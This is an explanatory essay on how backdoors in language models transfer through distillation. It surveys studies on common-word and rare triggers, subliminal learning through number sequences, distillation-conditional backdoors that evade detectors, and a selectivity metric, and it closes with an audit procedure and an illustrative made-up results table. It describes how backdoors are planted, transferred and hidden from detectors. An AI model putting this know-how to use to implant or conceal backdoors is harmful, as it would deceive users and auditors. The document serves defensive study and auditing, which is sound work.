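A student that has learned the backdoor gives the planted answer whenever its teacher does, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the backdoor. This is the row in the table of four outcomes where the backdoor fires in both models. When the models agree, a user therefore needs to know how likely the student was to inherit a backdoor and how to check whether it did.

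The first results on language models look reassuring. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 chatbots, including the one with the rare-word trigger, into clean Llama 2 chatbots. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10–93% of harmful requests and the students with at most 5.7%. The trigger raised compliance in three of the six students, by at most three percentage points.

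### Why common words are different

The triggers in those six models rarely or never appear in Alpaca, the distillation data. De Muri and colleagues' transferable backdoors instead use triggers made of common words, and they reached up to about 60% attack success in students. For comparison, students of a clean teacher usually complied with about 10% of harmful requests.

Triggers made of common words transfer to the student because those words often appear in ordinary prompts. Suppose a teacher answers in French when its trigger appears. A prompt containing just one of the trigger's words doesn't set off the backdoor, so the teacher answers in English and a reader would see nothing wrong. But the word might raise the probability of a French first token from 0.01% to 0.5%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities copies this small shift, and thousands of such prompts reinforce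 it.

De Muri and colleagues checked this explanation by removing every Alpaca prompt that contained a trigger word, then putting those prompts back in stages. The more they put back, the more often the trigger worked on the student.

### Training on text or on probabilities

A token with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about one of 200 answers, so a student that trains on the teacher's text should learn much less about the backdoor than one that trains on the teacher's probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026) tested this with Qwen and Gemma teachers that refuse every request containing a trigger. The students trained on either the teacher's text or its probabilities, using either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had written. None of this data demonstrated the backdoor.

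A second group of teachers, trained on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, was used to check whether that knowledge would pass to students too. The table shows averages over four students. Before distillation, the students refused 0.8% of requests with the common-word trigger and scored 26.3% on GPQA.

| What the student learned from | Refusals with a common-word trigger | Change in GPQA score |
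|---|---|---|
| Text of number sequences | 1.1% | +3.2 points |
| Text of answers to ordinary questions | 1.1% | +4.8 points |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 5.0% | +1.9 points |
| Probabilities on ordinary questions | 57.5% | +4.8 points |

The backdoor hardly transferred to students that learned from text. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 1.5% of triggered requests when it learned from text, but 85.5% when it learned from probabilities on ordinary questions, the highest rate for any student.

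Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels, presumably because it changes a teacher's outputs on many inputs, while a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present. But the GPQA gains are small, and some came from distillation itself. One student gained 3.5 points from the number sequences of a teacher trained on GPQA, and 2.0 points from those of a teacher that wasn't. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The same student scored 56.3% on it after learning from the number sequences of a teacher trained on the benchmark's practice questions, and 47.4% with the other teacher.

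The two studies' results differ on rare triggers. De Muri and colleagues also trained their student to match its teacher's probabilities, but the student did not respond to the teacher's rare trigger word. In the October 2026 experiment, the rare string "BadMagic" made the larger Gemma student refuse 41.5% of the time and the other three students 11.0–17.0% of the time. One possible reason is that the Gemma teacher refused every triggered request, while De Muri and colleagues' teacher complied with only 23%. It may also be easier to push a chatbot toward refusing harmless requests than toward answering harmful ones.

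Text gives much less protection if the trigger gets into the distillation prompts. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put a trigger in 2% of the prompts. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answered harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the student started from the same base model.

| Method | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
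|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |

In on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers, Fu and colleagues found that the backdoor passed to the student even when they discarded all harmful answers during training. The teacher's probabilities on harmless answers were enough to transfer it, so the student didn't need to write a harmful answer for the teacher to reinforce.

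Fu and colleagues also tested a defense that compares the teacher's probabilities for a prompt with those for a reworded version. If the two differ too much, the student learns from the reworded version's probabilities instead. The defense lowered the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. Four existing defenses, including fine-pruning and fine-tuning on clean data, left it between 30.8% and 55.0%.

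### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Number sequences can transmit preferences as well as benchmark knowledge. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained only on those lists came to prefer owls too. This transfer of a trait through unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

A backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name. The students learned only from number sequences, which contained no names or French. They still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. They never did so on prompts with male names or no name. The students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that were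 not in the teachers' training data.

Those students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student only on the text of the number sequences, they needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as much data. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. Training on text alone therefore slows the transfer of a backdoor but doesn't always prevent it.

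Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student made from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student made from Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, about the same as its 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's answers.

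*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait such as loving owls corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can predict those numbers better by moving its activations the same way, so it starts to love owls too. In another model, the owl direction has different side effects on numbers, so learning the numbers doesn't push the student toward owls as reliably.

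A shared base model helps a student inherit its teacher's flaw but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, taught small Pythia models to favor an animal and had them write number sequences to train students. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students favored the animal more than every control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two base models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

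Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student then named the cat as its favorite in 57–80% of answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Traits pass between different models much more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though they had removed bears from the training text. The student could still learn directly that the teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference reached the larger model once they left animal names out of the loss.

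A different base model also gives little protection against triggers made of common words. De Muri and colleagues distilled a Llama 2 teacher that answers in French when triggered. The trigger worked 62.8% of the time on a Llama 2 student and 68.6% on a Mistral student. Another teacher complied with harmful requests when triggered. Its Mistral student complied with about 21% of them whether or not the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the student was therefore much less safe than its teacher, which complied with 4%.

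### When the two models disagree only on look-alikes

*Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026) measures whether a student responds to the trigger specifically or to any strange string, which none of these success rates shows. Its teachers refuse any ordinary request that contains the string "tq". Each student learned from its teacher's answers and probabilities on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

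The test also uses six look-alike strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv". If a model refuses a share $A$ of requests that contain the exact trigger, and a share $C_j$ of requests that contain look-alike $j$, its selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

A selectivity of 1 means the model always refuses on "tq" and never on the other strings. A selectivity of 0 means it refuses as often on the other strings as on "tq", or doesn't respond to any of them. Each row of the table averages over three teachers and their students. "End" means the trigger came at the end of the request during training, and "random" means it came between any two words or at either end.

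| Models and trigger position | Teacher refuses on trigger | Teacher refuses on look-alikes | Student refuses on trigger | Student refuses on look-alikes | Selectivity, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 0.005 → 0.513 |
| Llama, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.294 → 0.910 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 0.866 → 0.805 |
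| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 0.450 → −0.026 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 0.612 → 0.190 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 0.858 → 0.537 |

In the first row, the Qwen teacher refuses whenever a request ends in an odd pair of letters. Its student learned a narrower rule but still refuses on the wrong string almost half the time.

A detector that compares these two models would mostly miss the trigger. Both refuse at least 94.5% of the time on inputs with "tq", so they disagree in at most 5.5% of cases. On look-alikes, they disagree in at least 55.3% of cases. The detector would therefore raise at least ten times as many alarms per look-alike as per real trigger. These alarms would still help an auditor searching for an unknown trigger, because they show that one of the models responds strangely to odd endings, but they would be little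 help to a service that screens inputs.

When the trigger's position was random, the Qwen backdoor mostly failed to transfer, so comparing the models works as intended. The Gemma student also lost selectivity, but this was because its backdoor transferred and became broader, so it refuses on more look-alikes than its teacher does. A student that has lost selectivity can therefore be safer or misfire more often, and only the separate refusal rates distinguish the two cases.

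The results also depend on where the test places the trigger. The Gemma teachers in the third row were trained with "tq" only at the end of requests, but they also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests with it in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% of those requests, compared with 85–88% when the trigger was at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle of requests would have concluded that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

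### Did the student learn it from the teacher?

The students could have learned the backdoor from the 150 triggered prompts even without a backdoored teacher, so the study includes control students trained without a teacher. They were trained on the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

For triggers at the end of the request, the Llama control had a selectivity of 0.886, almost the same as the distilled student's 0.910. The Gemma control had 0.771, compared with 0.805 for its distilled student. These students could have learned nearly the whole backdoor from 150 examples, so replacing the teacher with a clean one wouldn't help if the poisoned examples stayed in the data.

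The distilled student had a selectivity of 0.513, compared with only 0.013 for the Qwen control, so the teacher was essential here. Most of its contribution came through the text of its answers, since students trained on those answers without the teacher's probabilities reached 0.398.

The answers to the triggered prompts were the same refusal in both cases, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. The study suggests that a small Qwen student can fit a Qwen teacher's writing more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. Clean-looking answers from the suspect model can apparently help the student learn a backdoor even when they contain no trace of it.

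Students did not inherit the backdoor without the triggered prompts. Selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every model family and both trigger positions, even though the students still matched the teacher's probabilities. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' result for rare triggers but doesn't settle the conflict with the October 2026 experiment. That experiment didn't test look-alikes, and some of its students may have learned to refuse any request that contained something strange.

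All of this evidence comes from one two-letter trigger, one refusal sentence and models with at most 4 billion parameters. With Qwen, 60 triggered prompts were too few to transfer the backdoor and 150 were enough, but the threshold could differ for larger models or larger collections of prompts.

### A teacher that behaves and a student that doesn't

A student can also misbehave when its teacher doesn't. Earlier examples needed poisoned distillation data, as in Ma's experiments with a clean teacher. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Taught Well Learned Ill* that this can happen with clean data too, if an attacker prepares the teacher. Their "distillation-conditional backdoor" is inactive in the teacher and becomes active in the student.

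On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.5% of images in the teacher and on 77.3–99.9% in nine students, which covered three network designs and three distillation methods. On 50 ImageNet classes, the rates were 2.1% in the teacher and 53.0–92.0% in the students. Chen and colleagues also report that the teachers evaded seven existing detectors. Neural Cleanse flagged one of three teachers but identified the wrong classes.

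This backdoor is dangerous to a user who replaces the suspect model with a student, because the replacement is worse than the original. A user who runs both models would notice the backdoor as soon as somebody used the trigger. On CIFAR-10, teacher and student would disagree on at least 75.8% of triggered images. But a user who assumed the student was clean would trust the student's wrong answer.

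Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, question how much of this is really a backdoor, arguing that the triggers in such attacks are often strong enough to mislead models that nobody has tampered with. Chen and colleagues' tests partly fit this criticism. When they used a plain white patch as the trigger, it worked on the students for at most 2.1% of images. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of training such a teacher from a poor starting point, which would also explain it.

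Wang and Zhao's own backdoor doesn't have this weakness. Its triggers are almost invisible and hardly affect a clean model, yet Wang and Zhao report high attack success in students of various designs. The attacker didn't need to know the student's design, the distillation method or the user's images. The teacher's backdoor is also active, so teacher and student would usually agree on the planted answer. A clean model from another source would disagree with both.

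### How to audit a student

*Inherited or Learned?* recommends comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, testing several trigger positions and training a student without the teacher. Combined with the other findings, this gives an audit for any string or phrase that the user suspects of being a trigger:

1. **Give both models the same prompts.** Each prompt needs an unchanged version, a version with the suspected trigger and several versions with look-alikes. The study used 120 requests in eight versions and sampled eight answers to each, or 7,680 answers per model.
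2. **Use look-alikes of more than one kind.** One Qwen teacher refused when a request ended with "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Compared with sentences about the reply, such as a request for numbered steps, its selectivity was 0.927. Compared with sentences about outside circumstances, such as the weather on a trip, it was 0.171. An auditor who used only the first kind would have thought that the backdoor was precise.
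3. **Put the trigger in several positions**, including the middle and the end of the prompt.
4. **Judge answers by their meaning.** In the October 2026 experiment, students rarely repeated the teacher's refusal word for word. A search for the exact sentence found a refusal rate of 0.0% in every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests according to a language model acting as judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled answers.
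5. **Train a control student without the suspect model**, on the same prompts but with answers from people or another model.
6. **Add a second comparison model of different origin**, preferably one that has never trained on the suspect's outputs.

Here is a made-up result for a backdoor that makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests:

| Model | Refuses unchanged prompts | Refuses with suspected trigger | Refuses with look-alikes |
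|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 2% | 97% | 30% |
| Distilled student | 3% | 94% | 10% |
| Student trained without the suspect | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Unrelated public model | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The suspect and its student agree on most triggered prompts, so comparing only those two would miss the problem. The unrelated model's responses show that the string itself is no reason to refuse. The control student rarely refuses either, so the suspect must have contributed to the distilled student's refusals. If the control student had refused 90% of triggered prompts, the user would need to clean the training data as well as replace the teacher.

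The control student is informative only if it trains on the same data as the distilled student, including any poisoned answers. If the user collected only prompts and had a clean model answer them, the control can't learn a backdoor from poisoned answers. It then shows what the student would have been like with a clean teacher, but not whether someone else's answers were poisoned.

The second comparison model should differ from the suspect in more than its base model, because De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from Llama to Mistral. An independently trained model can't inherit anything from the suspect, though it might have its own backdoor or have been trained on some of the same poisoned data.

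If an unrelated model disagrees with the suspect on ordinary prompts, that matters less in an audit than in a detector, because the auditor first compares each model's behavior with and without the added string. If the string raises the suspect's refusal rate by 95 percentage points and leaves the unrelated model's unchanged, it matters little that the two models normally word their answers differently.

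The audit can test only the triggers that the auditor tries. Candidates could come from a scanner such as Bullwinkel and colleagues', or from the topics that activation-matched finetuning ranks highest. If the search finds no candidates, agreement between the suspect and its student doesn't show that the suspect has no backdoor.
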